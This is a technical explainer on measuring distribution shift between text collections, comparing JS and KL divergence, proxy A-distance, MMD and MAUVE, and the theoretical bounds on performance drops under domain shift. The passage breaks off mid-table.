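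Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, introduced the metric based on the square root of JS. Okamura (2025), in *Metrization of Powers of the Jensen–Shannon Divergence*, proved that no power of JS above ½ is a metric. The proof uses the fact that, for very similar distributions, JS grows roughly with the square of the gap between them. Halving the gap cuts JS to a quarter, so two half-steps add up to only half the direct value, which violates the triangle inequality. When JS is raised to a power p, each half-step is (¼)^p of the direct value, and two of them add up to at least the direct value only if p is ½ or less.

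The triangle inequality reduces the number of comparisons needed when there are many domains. If a new collection is 0.1 from book reviews, and book reviews are 0.5 from tweets, the new collection must be at least 0.4 from tweets, so a search for its nearest neighbour can skip the tweets. Okamura notes that such shortcuts speed up nearest-neighbour searches and k-means clustering. *Dialectometric analysis of language variation in Twitter* (2017) proposed the square root of JS for comparing word choice between dialects.

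Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues used divergences to check whether datasets form separate domains. They computed silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when texts are closer to their own group than to any other. With JS, the scores were −0.085 for part-of-speech tagging datasets, −0.064 for datasets of named entities (such as people and places) and 0.020 for reviews. By this measure, texts were about as close to another dataset as to their own. But they compared individual texts, whose word frequencies are very noisy, so the scores could have missed real differences between the datasets.

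The metric property matters little for forecasting performance drops. Taking the square root of a divergence doesn't change the order of the domain pairs, so it leaves rank correlations with the drops unchanged, though it can alter Pearson's r. Performance drops also don't behave like distances, since they can be negative and can depend on the direction of transfer.

### Performance drops depend on direction

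Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues' part-of-speech experiments with DistilBERT, a 2019 language model, show how much the source drop can differ between the two directions. A model trained on the LINES collection scored 97.38 on its own test set and 88.76 on newsgroup posts, a source drop of 8.62 points. A model trained on the newsgroup posts scored 95.92 on its own test set and 93.83 on LINES, a source drop of 2.09 points. JS is the same in both directions, so a forecast based on JS alone must also be the same. The best single forecast, 5.36 points, is off by about 3.3 points in each direction.

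Part of this asymmetry comes from the difficulty of the test sets. The target drops are 7.16 and 3.55 points, which are closer together but still differ by a factor of two. In the named-entity experiments, the larger drop even changes sides:

| Transfer | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|
| Train on news, test on tweets | 53 | 13 |
| Train on tweets, test on news | −16 | 24 |

A directed measure could in principle distinguish the two directions, but in these experiments KL correlated with source drops no better overall than JS did.

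### A language model's loss follows KL

The case for a directed measure is strongest for language models scored on loss. The loss on a word is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, so a confident correct prediction costs little and a surprise costs a lot. Suppose a model's predictions match the word frequencies of its training text, P. Its average loss on words from Q is

−Σ Q(w) · log₂P(w)
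= −Σ Q(w) · log₂Q(w) + Σ Q(w) · log₂[Q(w)/P(w)]
= H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the loss of a perfect model of the target text, and KL(Q‖P) is the extra loss from having learned P instead. The equation holds for any model if P stands for the model's own predictions. An analyst who replaces these predictions with word counts from the training text is assuming that the predictions match that text, which is only approximately true of real models.

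Suppose P is a broad collection that uses "the", "good", "story" and "lens" equally often, and Q is a narrow one that uses only "the" and "good", also equally often.

| Bits per word | Train on broad P, test on narrow Q | Train on narrow Q, test on broad P |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the transferred model | 2 | infinite |
| Loss of a model trained on the test domain | 1 | 2 |
| KL of test text from training text | 1 | infinite |
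| JS | 0.311 | 0.311 |

The model trained on the broad collection puts half its probability on words that never appear in the narrow one, which adds 1 bit per word to its loss there. The model trained on the narrow collection gives "story" and "lens" zero probability, so its loss on the broad collection is infinite. In practice, neural models give every token some probability, so the loss would be large but finite. JS is 0.311 bits in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

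If a rise in loss counts as a drop in performance, the target drop is exactly KL(Q‖P), while the source drop is KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P). In the example, moving from the broad collection to the narrow one gives a target drop of 1 bit but a source drop of zero, because the model trained on the broad collection has a loss of 2 bits on both. The narrow text is easier to predict, which offsets the extra loss from having trained on the wrong distribution.

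The broader of two collections can be the riskier one to train on if it lacks something common in the target. Osaki (2026) shows this with small examples in *A Note on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions*. In one of them, p and q are distributions over ten categories, and p is broader by the usual entropy-based measures, but it almost entirely lacks one category that makes up a quarter of q. Training on p and testing on q would require 4.23 extra bits per item, compared with 0.51 bits in the other direction.

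KL can also differ between the two directions when the distributions are equally broad. In another of Osaki's examples, q contains the same ten probabilities as p, but in a different order. KL is 0.870 bits in one direction and 0.581 in the other, while JS is 0.156 bits.

Osaki also compared six groups of COVID-19 preprints after sorting them into 500 topic clusters. For each of the 15 pairs, Osaki took the difference between the two KL directions. This difference had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the gap between each group's share of papers in topics the other nearly lacked, but at most 0.35 with differences in breadth. Osaki cautions that the 0.81 is not independent confirmation, because both quantities come from the same distributions. The result still suggests reporting the share of target text that falls in words or topics nearly absent from the source alongside any directed divergence.

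### KL adds up along a sequence and JS does not

Models read sequences, not isolated words. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the words before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The KL divergence between two distributions over sequences of n words is therefore

KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ E[KL(Q(· | c) ‖ P(· | c))]

where t runs from 1 to n, c is the text before word t, and E is the average over texts drawn from Q. If the words are independent draws, the KL for n words is simply n times the KL for one. A language model's total loss adds up in the same way, so KL per word remains meaningful at any length.

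JS doesn't add up like this, because its midpoint mixes whole sequences. It corresponds to tossing one coin and then drawing the entire sequence from the chosen collection, not tossing a new coin for each word. For the broad and narrow collections, with words drawn independently, the values are:

| Words in the sequence | KL(Q‖P), bits | JS, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.549 |
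| 5 | 5 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.994 |

Ten words are nearly always enough to tell which collection a sequence came from, so JS is already close to its maximum at that length. Any consistent difference between two collections, however slight, would push JS towards its maximum as sequences get longer. A JS value computed from single words therefore can't be compared with one computed from whole sentences. Dividing by length doesn't help, because JS can't exceed that maximum and the result shrinks towards zero as sequences get longer.

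The Qwen team avoided this by computing JS separately at each token, giving both models the same preceding text. JS was close to zero at more than 83% of positions in one comparison and more than 98% in another, a pattern that a single value per sequence could have hidden. But the team used text written by the model that had undergone reinforcement learning, and text from the original model could have given a different average. The measurement therefore still involves a choice of direction, even though JS is symmetric at every position.

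A unigram KL captures only part of the extra loss because it leaves out context. Kim and colleagues point out that cross-entropy over longer word sequences also splits into a term that is fixed for a given target and a KL term conditional on the preceding words, but sparse counts make that KL term hard to estimate.

### Choosing between them

A symmetric measure suits questions that treat both collections the same way, such as which domains resemble each other or how to arrange them on a map. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) similarly uses the square root of JS when neither the order of the texts nor their relative comprehensiveness matters. JS is also a sensible default for small collections, where KL could depend largely on the smoothing rule.

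The directed measure KL(Q‖P) suits ranking several training sets against one fixed target, especially when the score is a language model's loss. The target's entropy, H(Q), is the same for every training set, so ranking by KL gives the same order as ranking by expected loss. Kim and colleagues used unigram cross-entropy in this way to compare pretraining collections. If the training sets are small enough for missing words to matter, the skew divergence with one fixed α is still directed and treats every training set the same way.

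The two kinds of measure can rank training sets differently. Suppose the target is the narrow collection, half "the" and half "good". One candidate training set is the broad collection, with all four words in equal shares, and the other contains only "the" and "good", in a ratio of 95 to 5. The second is closer to the target by JS, at 0.205 bits against 0.311, but the broad collection is closer by KL, at 1.00 bits against 1.20. A model that matched its training text would have lower loss on the target if it were trained on the broad collection.

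## Proxy A-distance and measures computed on embeddings

A word-count divergence can detect only differences in the words or word sequences being counted. Another approach is to train a classifier to tell source text from target text and measure its error rate. If it does no better than guessing, the classifier has detected no difference between the two collections. The proxy A-distance (PAD) converts this error rate into a distance. Other measures compare the texts' embeddings directly, without a classifier.

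### Computing PAD

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proposed PAD in 2006, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. An analyst computes it in six steps:

1. Draw equal numbers of texts from the source and the target.
2. Label each text with its domain, for example 0 for book reviews and 1 for camera reviews. Whether a review is positive or negative plays no part.
3. Shuffle the texts and set some of them aside.
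4. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the domain.
5. Measure e, the share of the held-out texts that the classifier assigns to the wrong domain.
6. Compute PAD = 2(1 − 2e).

An error of 50% gives a PAD of 0, an error of 10% gives 1.6, and an error of zero gives 2.

The two samples must be the same size because a classifier can exploit an imbalance. If there are nine book reviews for every camera review, a classifier that labels every review "book" has an error of only 10%, which gives a PAD of 1.6, even though it has learned nothing about how the reviews differ. The error must come from held-out texts because a flexible classifier can memorise its training texts. Its error on those texts could then be low enough to give a high PAD even for two halves of the same collection.

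Some papers use a different scale. Elsahar and Gallé define PAD as 1 − 2e, as do Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues, so their maximum is 1. A reported PAD of 0.8 means an error of 10% on their scale and 30% on the original.

The "A" in the name stands for a family of sets of texts, such as "all reviews that contain the word lens". The A-distance is twice the largest gap between the two domains' shares of any set in the family:

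A-distance = 2 · max |P(A) − Q(A)|

Every yes-or-no classifier defines such a set, A, made up of the texts it labels as target. The classifier's error on samples of equal size is e = ½[P(A) + 1 − Q(A)], so 1 − 2e = Q(A) − P(A). Finding the set on which the domains differ most therefore means finding the classifier with the lowest error. For linear classifiers, even approximating this minimum error is computationally intractable in general. Ben-David and colleagues instead used the error of a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way, so their measure is a proxy for the A-distance.

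### How PAD relates to total variation distance and JS

If the family includes every possible set, the A-distance equals the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q, which is twice the total variation distance. *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) gives an equivalent form, 2(1 − Σ min[P(x), Q(x)]), where the sum measures how much the two distributions overlap.

In the four-word example, suppose a classifier is given one word and must predict which collection it came from. The best strategy is to choose the collection where the word is more frequent.

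| Word | Book reviews (P) | Camera reviews (Q) | Overlap | Best guess | Probability of "book" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Book | 5/9 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Either | 1/2 |
| story | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Book | 2/3 |
| lens | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Camera | 0 |

The overlap adds up to 0.8, so the total variation distance is 0.2. The lowest possible error is half the overlap, or 0.4, so PAD is 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4.

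JS is related to the log loss of the same classifier when it outputs a probability, as in the last column, instead of a verdict. The log loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct collection. For the best possible classifier, it is 0.884 bits, which is exactly 1 − JS. On average, seeing a word removes JS bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about which collection it came from, and the log loss is what remains.

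This lets analysts estimate JS even for whole reviews or embeddings, which are too varied to count. No classifier can have a lower expected log loss than the best one, so 1 minus the held-out log loss is a lower bound on JS, apart from sampling error.

The classifier's probabilities can also estimate KL. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the fact that a perfect classifier's odds equal the ratio of the two distributions times a known constant. With samples of equal size, that constant is 1, and the odds of "camera" for a word are Q(w)/P(w). Averaging log₂ of these odds over target text gives KL(Q‖P), which is infinite here because the odds for "lens" are infinite.

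PAD and JS can rank pairs of collections differently. Suppose one collection is 60% "the" and 40% "good", and another is 40% "the" and 60% "good". The best error and PAD are both 0.4, as they were for the reviews, but JS is 0.029 bits, a quarter of its value for the reviews. PAD depends only on how often the best guess is right, whereas JS also depends on how certain each guess can be. JS is higher for the reviews because "lens" occurs only in the camera reviews, so a guess based on that word is certain to be right. When the total variation distance is 0.2, as in both examples, JS can be anywhere from 0.029 to 0.2 bits.

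### Text length, features and classifier strength

In practice, the classifier reads a whole review rather than a single word, which makes the domains much easier to tell apart. If words are drawn independently, a ten-word camera review contains "lens" with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and a book review never does. The rule "camera if it contains lens" then has an error of about 5%, so PAD is at least 1.78, compared with 0.4 for single words. PAD values for tweets therefore cannot be compared with those for long articles, even if the difference in vocabulary is the same.

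The features matter just as much. Ben-David and colleagues compared financial news from the *Wall Street Journal* with biomedical abstracts, using 500,000 words from each. They measured PAD with three sets of features and used the same features to train a part-of-speech tagger on 100 sentences of financial news. The second column below is calculated from their PAD values.

| Features | Error in telling the domains apart | PAD | Tagging error on biomedical text |
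|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 million original features | 5% | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 44% | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations learned from both domains | 45% | 0.211 | 21.6% |

PAD ranged from near its maximum to near zero across the three rows, even though the text was the same. A low PAD also didn't guarantee good tagging. Random combinations blurred the difference between nouns and verbs as well as the difference between domains. The learned combinations hid the difference between domains but preserved grammatical distinctions. They came from structural correspondence learning, which describes each feature by how often it occurs alongside features common to both domains.

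Later work found no consistent effect of learned features on PAD. *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019) measured PAD with a linear classifier before and after learning new features. PAD rose on a spam dataset, fell on Reuters news, and rose in some cases and fell in others on newsgroup posts, although the method performed well on all of them. A change in PAD caused by new features is therefore weak evidence about how well a model will transfer.

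A more flexible classifier can find differences that a simpler one misses. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) used both a linear classifier and a deeper neural network for the domain task. A linear classifier on word counts cannot tell "good, not bad" in one collection from "bad, not good" in another, but a neural network that processes words in order may. A more flexible classifier also needs more training text, and with too little it may do worse on held-out text than a simpler one. A low PAD can therefore mean that the collections are alike, that the classifier was too simple or that it had too little data.

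Ben-David and colleagues deliberately restricted the family of classifiers. The theorem behind PAD concerns a particular kind of task model, so the measure can ignore differences that no classifier of that kind can detect. If a powerful neural network is used to measure the shift for a simple linear task model, the measured shift could include differences that don't affect the linear model.

### Saturation

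PAD becomes uninformative when the classifier makes almost no errors. An error rate of 1% gives a PAD of 1.96 and an error rate of 0.1% gives 1.996, so all pairs of collections with error rates of 1% or less fall within the top 2% of the scale. Sampling noise then obscures their order. With 1,000 held-out texts, 10 mistakes give a PAD of 1.96 and 5 give 1.98, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

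Modern encoders, the neural networks that produce embeddings, make this common because they capture topic, tone, format and spelling together. Elsahar and Gallé already reported values close to the limit in 2019. They used a recurrent neural network as the domain classifier to compare 23 kinds of English review, 21 of them Amazon product categories. Converted to the original scale, their PAD values ran from roughly 1.3 to 2, so even the most similar categories were fairly easy to tell apart.

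The classifier may also rely on details that have nothing to do with the task. Elsahar and Gallé give the example of the "To:" field in newsgroup posts, which reveals where a text came from but is arguably irrelevant to finding the names in it. As an extreme case, they added one marker to the start of every source review and a different one to every target review. The markers had no bearing on whether a review was positive, but PAD rose to its maximum for every pair of domains. Stripping headers, web addresses and other boilerplate before computing PAD removes the most obvious clues but can't remove subtler ones.

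*The Data Representativeness Criterion* points out that the definition of PAD doesn't specify what value counts as "similar". A PAD of 1.6 may be large for two samples of legal contracts but small for two random websites, so an analyst needs reference values from pairs of collections whose relationship is already known.

### PAD*, computed on the task model's own representation

Elsahar and Gallé proposed a variant called PAD* to make the measure ignore irrelevant differences. A neural network for sentiment analysis first turns a review into a list of numbers and then predicts the sentiment from that list with a final linear layer. If training has gone well, the list should retain what matters for sentiment and discard much of the rest. PAD* measures how well a classifier can tell the domains apart from that list alone:

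1. Train the task model on labelled source text.
2. Freeze the part of the model that produces the last hidden layer.
3. Run source and target texts through it, and keep the resulting representations.
4. Train a domain classifier on these representations, and convert its error as before.

Only the first step requires labels, and it requires them only for the source. In the review experiments, PAD* ranged from about 1.0 to 1.8 on the original scale, so it was further from saturation than PAD.

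The added markers showed that the task model does not always discard irrelevant details. With a two-layer task model, PAD* was also at or near its maximum for every pair, but with five layers it varied between pairs again. Elsahar and Gallé suggest that the higher layers of deep models learn to ignore the marker because it doesn't help with the task.

PAD* can also reflect the dependence on direction that JS misses. PAD is symmetric, since swapping the labels 0 and 1 leaves the error unchanged, but PAD* uses a representation learned from the source, so training on books and testing on cameras can give a different value from the reverse. Elsahar and Gallé found that PAD* forecast drops in sentiment accuracy better than PAD did. However, computing PAD* requires access to the model's internal layers, which providers of commercial language models often don't give.

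### The classifier two-sample test

Even two samples from the same source will produce a PAD slightly above or below zero. A two-sample test assesses whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses a version that uses a classifier. It follows the same steps as PAD but reports the held-out accuracy, 1 − e, and compares it with the accuracy expected from guessing.

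If the two distributions are identical, the number of correct answers on n held-out texts is distributed like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. The accuracy is approximately normal, with mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√n). For 1,000 held-out texts, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. On the PAD scale, the standard deviation is 2/√n, or 0.063, and the threshold is about 0.10. PAD averages zero on held-out text when the sources are the same, whereas sampling noise always pushes a JS computed from word counts upwards.

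Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derived the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power at the 5% level is approximately

Φ[(ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true accuracy of 55%, the power is 41% with 200 held-out texts and 94% with 1,000. Analysts with little text therefore face a trade-off, because each text set aside for testing is one fewer for training the classifier.

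In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared papers from different subject categories of a machine learning conference, with 138 to 394 test examples per comparison. A neural network with 20 hidden units detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of categories. When both samples came from the same category, it wrongly detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

The test can also help explain a shift. The texts that the classifier assigns to a domain most confidently show where the collections differ, and a simple classifier's weights show which features distinguish them. Ruder and colleagues used a similar classifier to select training data, scoring each source text by its estimated probability of belonging to the target domain. But a significant result doesn't measure the size of the shift, because with enough text the test will detect a difference too small to affect any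 model.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of embeddings without training a classifier. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) define it as the largest difference that any function in a certain class can have between its average on one sample and its average on the other. The A-distance has the same form, but its functions are yes-or-no classifiers. MMD uses smooth functions, for which the maximum has an exact formula.

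The formula relies on a kernel k(x, y), which expresses how similar two embeddings are as a single number. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. The squared MMD is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are source texts, and y and y′ are target texts. It is large when texts resemble others from their own domain more than they resemble texts from the other. Mathematically, the kernel converts each embedding into a longer, possibly infinite, list of features, and MMD is the distance between the two domains' averages of these lists.

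Suppose that each embedding is a single number. The source has one text at 0 and one at 2, and the target has two texts at 1. Both averages are 1, so comparing them shows no difference. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the three averages in the formula are 0.568, 1 and 0.607, which gives an MMD² of 0.355 and an MMD of about 0.60. The MMD is above zero because the kernel is sensitive to the spread of the texts as well as their average.

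The result depends heavily on σ. If σ is 10, all the texts look nearly identical, and MMD in the example falls to 0.009. If σ is very small, every text resembles only itself, and MMD is large even between two small samples from the same source. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues used their software's default of 0.05 throughout. At that setting, the Gaussian similarity of two embeddings that are 1 apart is e⁻²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. They also tested three other kernels, including one that uses the negative distance between embeddings and so has no σ. Analysts who use a Gaussian kernel can base σ on the typical distance between their own embeddings instead of using a default.

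### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (2021) introduced a score of the same name for comparing machine-written text with human text, and researchers have since used it to compare domains. MAUVE replaces words with clusters of similar texts and then computes KL divergences in much the same way as for word counts:

1. Embed every text with a language model.
2. Pool the embeddings from both domains and group them into clusters.
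3. Compute the share of each domain's texts in each cluster. This gives two distributions, P and Q, over the same list of clusters.
4. Form mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for many values of λ between 0 and 1.
5. For each mixture, compute KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R) in nats, and plot a point at exp[−c · KL(Q‖R)] on the horizontal axis and exp[−c · KL(P‖R)] on the vertical axis, where c is a scaling constant.
6. Measure the area under the resulting curve.

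Clustering is necessary because almost every text has a unique embedding. Without it, the two domains would have no items in common, just as two sets of reviews rarely share a whole sentence. The mixtures keep the KL divergences finite, as the midpoint does in JS. One of MAUVE's mixtures, at λ = ½, is the midpoint M, and the average of the two KL divergences for that mixture is JS.

If the four words in the review example were clusters, MAUVE would be about 0.73 with c = 5, the usual setting, and about 0.98 with c = 1, so scores computed with different values of c aren't comparable. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no clusters in common score 0.004 at c = 5. MAUVE is symmetric because swapping P and Q reflects the curve about its diagonal and leaves the area unchanged.

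*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) tested which steps in computing MAUVE matter most. Other ways of estimating the divergences, including one based on a classifier, worked nearly as well as clustering when properly tuned. Replacing the embeddings with counts of five-word sequences made the scores agree much less with human judgements of text quality. The embeddings therefore seem to account for most of MAUVE's usefulness, at least for evaluating generated text.

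In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) computed MAUVE using 1,000 prompts from each of the two sets being compared. They took the embeddings from the language models they were testing, averaging the final layer over each prompt. Random samples from the same pool of prompts scored 0.96 on average rather than 1, a baseline equivalent to the noise floor for JS. The choice of embedding model made a modest difference. For prompts collected at different times, the average score was 0.51 with embeddings from Llama3-8B and 0.55 with those from Qwen2.5-14B.

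### Data and computation

| Measure | Work for each new pair of collections | Identical distributions | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS on word counts | Compare two lists of frequencies | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| PAD | Train a domain classifier | 0 | 2 |
| PAD* | Train a domain classifier for each direction | 0 | 2 |
| Classifier two-sample test | Train a domain classifier | 50% accuracy | 100% accuracy |
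| MMD | Compare every text with every other | 0 | Depends on the kernel |
| MAUVE | Cluster the pooled embeddings | 1 | 0.004 (c = 5) |

Word counts require by far the least computation. An ordinary computer can count the words in each collection once and reuse the counts for every comparison. MMD and MAUVE also need to embed each collection only once if the encoder stays the same, but embedding passes every text through a neural network.

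PAD needs a new classifier for every pair. Elsahar and Gallé's 23 review domains form 253 pairs, or 506 when direction matters, as it does for PAD*. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT as their domain classifier and tried eight combinations of settings for each pair. Eight domains form 28 pairs, so this takes at least 224 training runs. They recommend PAD only when there are enough examples to train the classifier well. Embedding the texts once and training a simple linear classifier on the embeddings for each pair takes less computation.

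The number of kernel calculations MMD requires grows with the square of the sample size. Comparing 1,000 texts from each set takes about 2 million, and comparing 100,000 from each takes about 20 billion. Gretton and colleagues describe approximations whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of texts, but these can be much less sensitive. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's comparison of conference papers, the full version of MMD detected the differences in 88% to 100% of trials, while a fast version detected them in 24% to 97%.

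Measures based on embeddings can work with far fewer texts than word counts need, because an encoder places related words near each other. A review that mentions an "aperture" can count as similar to one that mentions a "lens", even if neither word occurs in both samples. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues used 1,000 sentences per domain for MMD and averaged over three random draws. But small samples can miss rare material. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 60% chance of missing a type that makes up one in 2,000, whereas a word count over the full collection would include it.

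## What theory guarantees about the drop

PAD came out of an attempt to prove how much error a classifier can make on text unlike its training text. The resulting theorems set upper limits on the target error, but these limits are usually far above the errors models actually make, and each relies on an assumption that only target labels could confirm.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit. For a classifier h that chooses between two answers, it is

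target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of source texts that h labels wrongly, which an analyst can measure on held-out source text.

The divergence d, or HΔH-divergence, measures only the differences between the two unlabelled collections that matter to a chosen class of models, H, such as all linear classifiers on word counts. For any two models in H, the share of texts on which they disagree may differ between the source and the target. The divergence is twice the largest such gap across all pairs of models in H. The simpler H-divergence uses single models instead of pairs, and is the A-distance for the sets of texts that models in H can pick out.

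λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single model in H can achieve. Call that model h*.

The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong on target text only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The share of text on which they disagree is at most ½d higher for target text than for source text. On source text, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these terms gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 10%, d is 0.2 and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 24%.

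A richer class H tends to lower λ and raise d. If H contains only the two models that give every text the same answer, d is zero for any two collections, but λ is large. If H contains every possible model, d equals twice the total variation distance.

The bound needs a value at least as large as d, but PAD, which is used in place of d, can be lower. PAD estimates the H-divergence, which is no higher than d. The estimate comes from an ordinarily trained classifier, which may not be the best one in H, so PAD can be lower than the H-divergence too. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this.

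Even this low estimate usually makes the bound uninformative. Elsahar and Gallé's lowest PAD for two review categories was about 1.3, so ½d alone would allow the error to rise by at least 65 percentage points. When Ben-David and colleagues used apparel reviews as the target, the estimated distance from book or DVD reviews was well above ½, the error rate of guessing. They found that the bound and the measured error followed curves of similar shape, though they did not intend their figures as estimates of the true error.

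The full theorem adds another term, because analysts estimate d from samples:

4√{[2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)] / m}

Here m is the number of unlabelled texts from each domain, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models in H are. The linear classifiers in the apparel experiment had a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each domain and δ at 5%, the term is about 9.7, well above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take around 420 million reviews from each domain.

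This problem also affects neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image classification and found every one vacuous, meaning too high to guarantee anything. Sampling terms accounted for much of the excess.

Estimating λ requires labelled target text, because λ includes the target error of h*. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough labelled target text would have no need to adapt a source classifier. They treated λ as negligible for product reviews, because a classifier that gives positive weight to all positive words and negative weight to all negative ones probably works for every product. That is plausible for reviews, though words such as "unpredictable", whose sentiment depends on the product, weaken the assumption. In the worst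 case of concept shift, the texts stay the same but every label reverses, so d is zero and λ is 1.

### A simpler limit from JS divergence

Suppose that the model is fixed and the shift is a pure covariate shift. Let w(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on text x. It is the same in both domains, because neither the model nor the right answers have changed. The target error minus the source error is

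Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · w(x)

where the sum runs over whole texts. Since w(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the model is always wrong on texts that are more common in the target and always right on the others. It then equals the total variation distance, TV(P, Q). The error cannot fall by more than this either, so

|change in error| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The next step uses Pinsker's inequality, which *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) gives in a form equivalent to KL(P‖M) ≥ 2 · TV(P, M)² / ln 2, with KL in bits. The midpoint M is half as far from P as Q is, so TV(P, M) = ½TV(P, Q), and KL(P‖M) is at least TV(P, Q)² / (2 ln 2). The same holds for KL(Q‖M), and therefore for their average, JS. Rearranging gives

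TV(P, Q) ≤ √(2 ln 2 · JS)

| JS between whole texts, bits | Largest possible change in error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.00007 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 59 |
| 0.72 or more | 100 |

The limit on the drop grows with the square root of JS, so a hundredfold cut in JS lowers it only tenfold. Guaranteeing a drop of no more than one point requires a JS of 0.00007 bits or less. Kim and colleagues measured at least 0.0002 bits even between two halves of the same web collection, using only single words and billions of tokens.

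A sharper inequality would barely tighten the limit. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) studies the best possible relations between total variation distance and symmetric divergences. For a JS divergence of 0.05 bits, the best possible limit is still 26 points. At 0.5 bits, it is 78 points, compared with 83 from the formula.

The limit applies to accuracy and other scores that average a value between 0 and 1 over texts, but not to a language model's loss, which has no maximum.

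Shui, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond H-Divergence*, extended the approach to other shifts by using the JS divergence between joint distributions of texts and answers. Their published limit on the rise in error, √(JS/2), is too small. Two collections with no texts in common have a JS of 1 bit, which limits the rise to 71 points, but a model could be right on every source text and wrong on every target text, a rise of 100 points. Replacing the constant 1/√2 with √(2 ln 2) corrects the theorem.

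Their approach also splits the shift into a part for the texts and a part for the answers given each text. Measuring the second part requires target labels, as measuring λ does. Under pure label shift, the divergence between the two sets of answer proportions is enough to bound the change in error. In Glorot and colleagues' data, 12% of book reviews and 37% of cell phone reviews were negative. If nothing else differed, no classifier's error could change by more than 25 percentage points.

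### Why the limit does not forecast the drop

Suppose that 37% of source reviews and 63% of target reviews are long, and that the domains differ in no other way. The total variation distance is 0.26 and JS is 0.05 bits. The change in error depends on how well the model handles each kind of review:

| Error on long reviews | Error on short reviews | Source error | Target error | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
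| 100% | 0% | 37% | 63% | +26 |
| 12% | 8% | 9.5% | 10.5% | +1 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 63% | 37% | −26 |

JS is the same in every row. The change equals the 26-point shift in the share of long reviews times the gap between the model's error rates on long and short reviews. JS contains no information about that gap.

Mohri's lecture slides, *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, give a more general version of this. If a is the set of texts that a model gets wrong, its error changes by exactly |Q(a) − P(a)|. Total variation distance is the largest such difference for any set of texts, and a model's mistakes will rarely form that set. A forecast therefore needs experimental evidence of how much shifts in practice change the frequency of the texts that models get wrong.

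### Word frequencies understate the divergence between texts

The limit uses the JS between whole texts, but analysts usually compute JS from word frequencies. The data-processing inequality connects the two: applying the same operation to both collections cannot increase the JS between them. This is intuitive if we think of JS as the information an item provides about which collection it came from, since discarding part of a text cannot add to that information. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses the inequality in its proofs.

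Drawing one random word from each text is such an operation, so the JS between the resulting word distributions is at most the JS between whole texts, and it can be far lower. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, and one of them makes up 37% of the source and 63% of the target. The JS between the single-word distributions is 0.05 bits, which seems to limit the change in error to 26 points. But if each review contains 100 such words, drawn independently, the total variation distance between whole reviews is about 0.99, so the true limit is about 99 points.

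The argument requires every text to have equal weight, but analysts normally pool all the words, which gives long texts more weight, so the inequality can fail. Suppose 99% of reviews in both domains consist of the single word "good". The other 1% are 1,000 words long and repeat "story" in the source and "lens" in the target. JS is 0.01 bits between whole reviews but 0.91 bits between the pooled word counts. Averaging the word frequencies of individual texts or using texts of equal length avoids this problem.

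Word frequencies can also match exactly when the texts call for different reading. Suppose that each domain contains two reviews in equal numbers:

| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Source | It's not bad, it's good | It's not good, it's bad |
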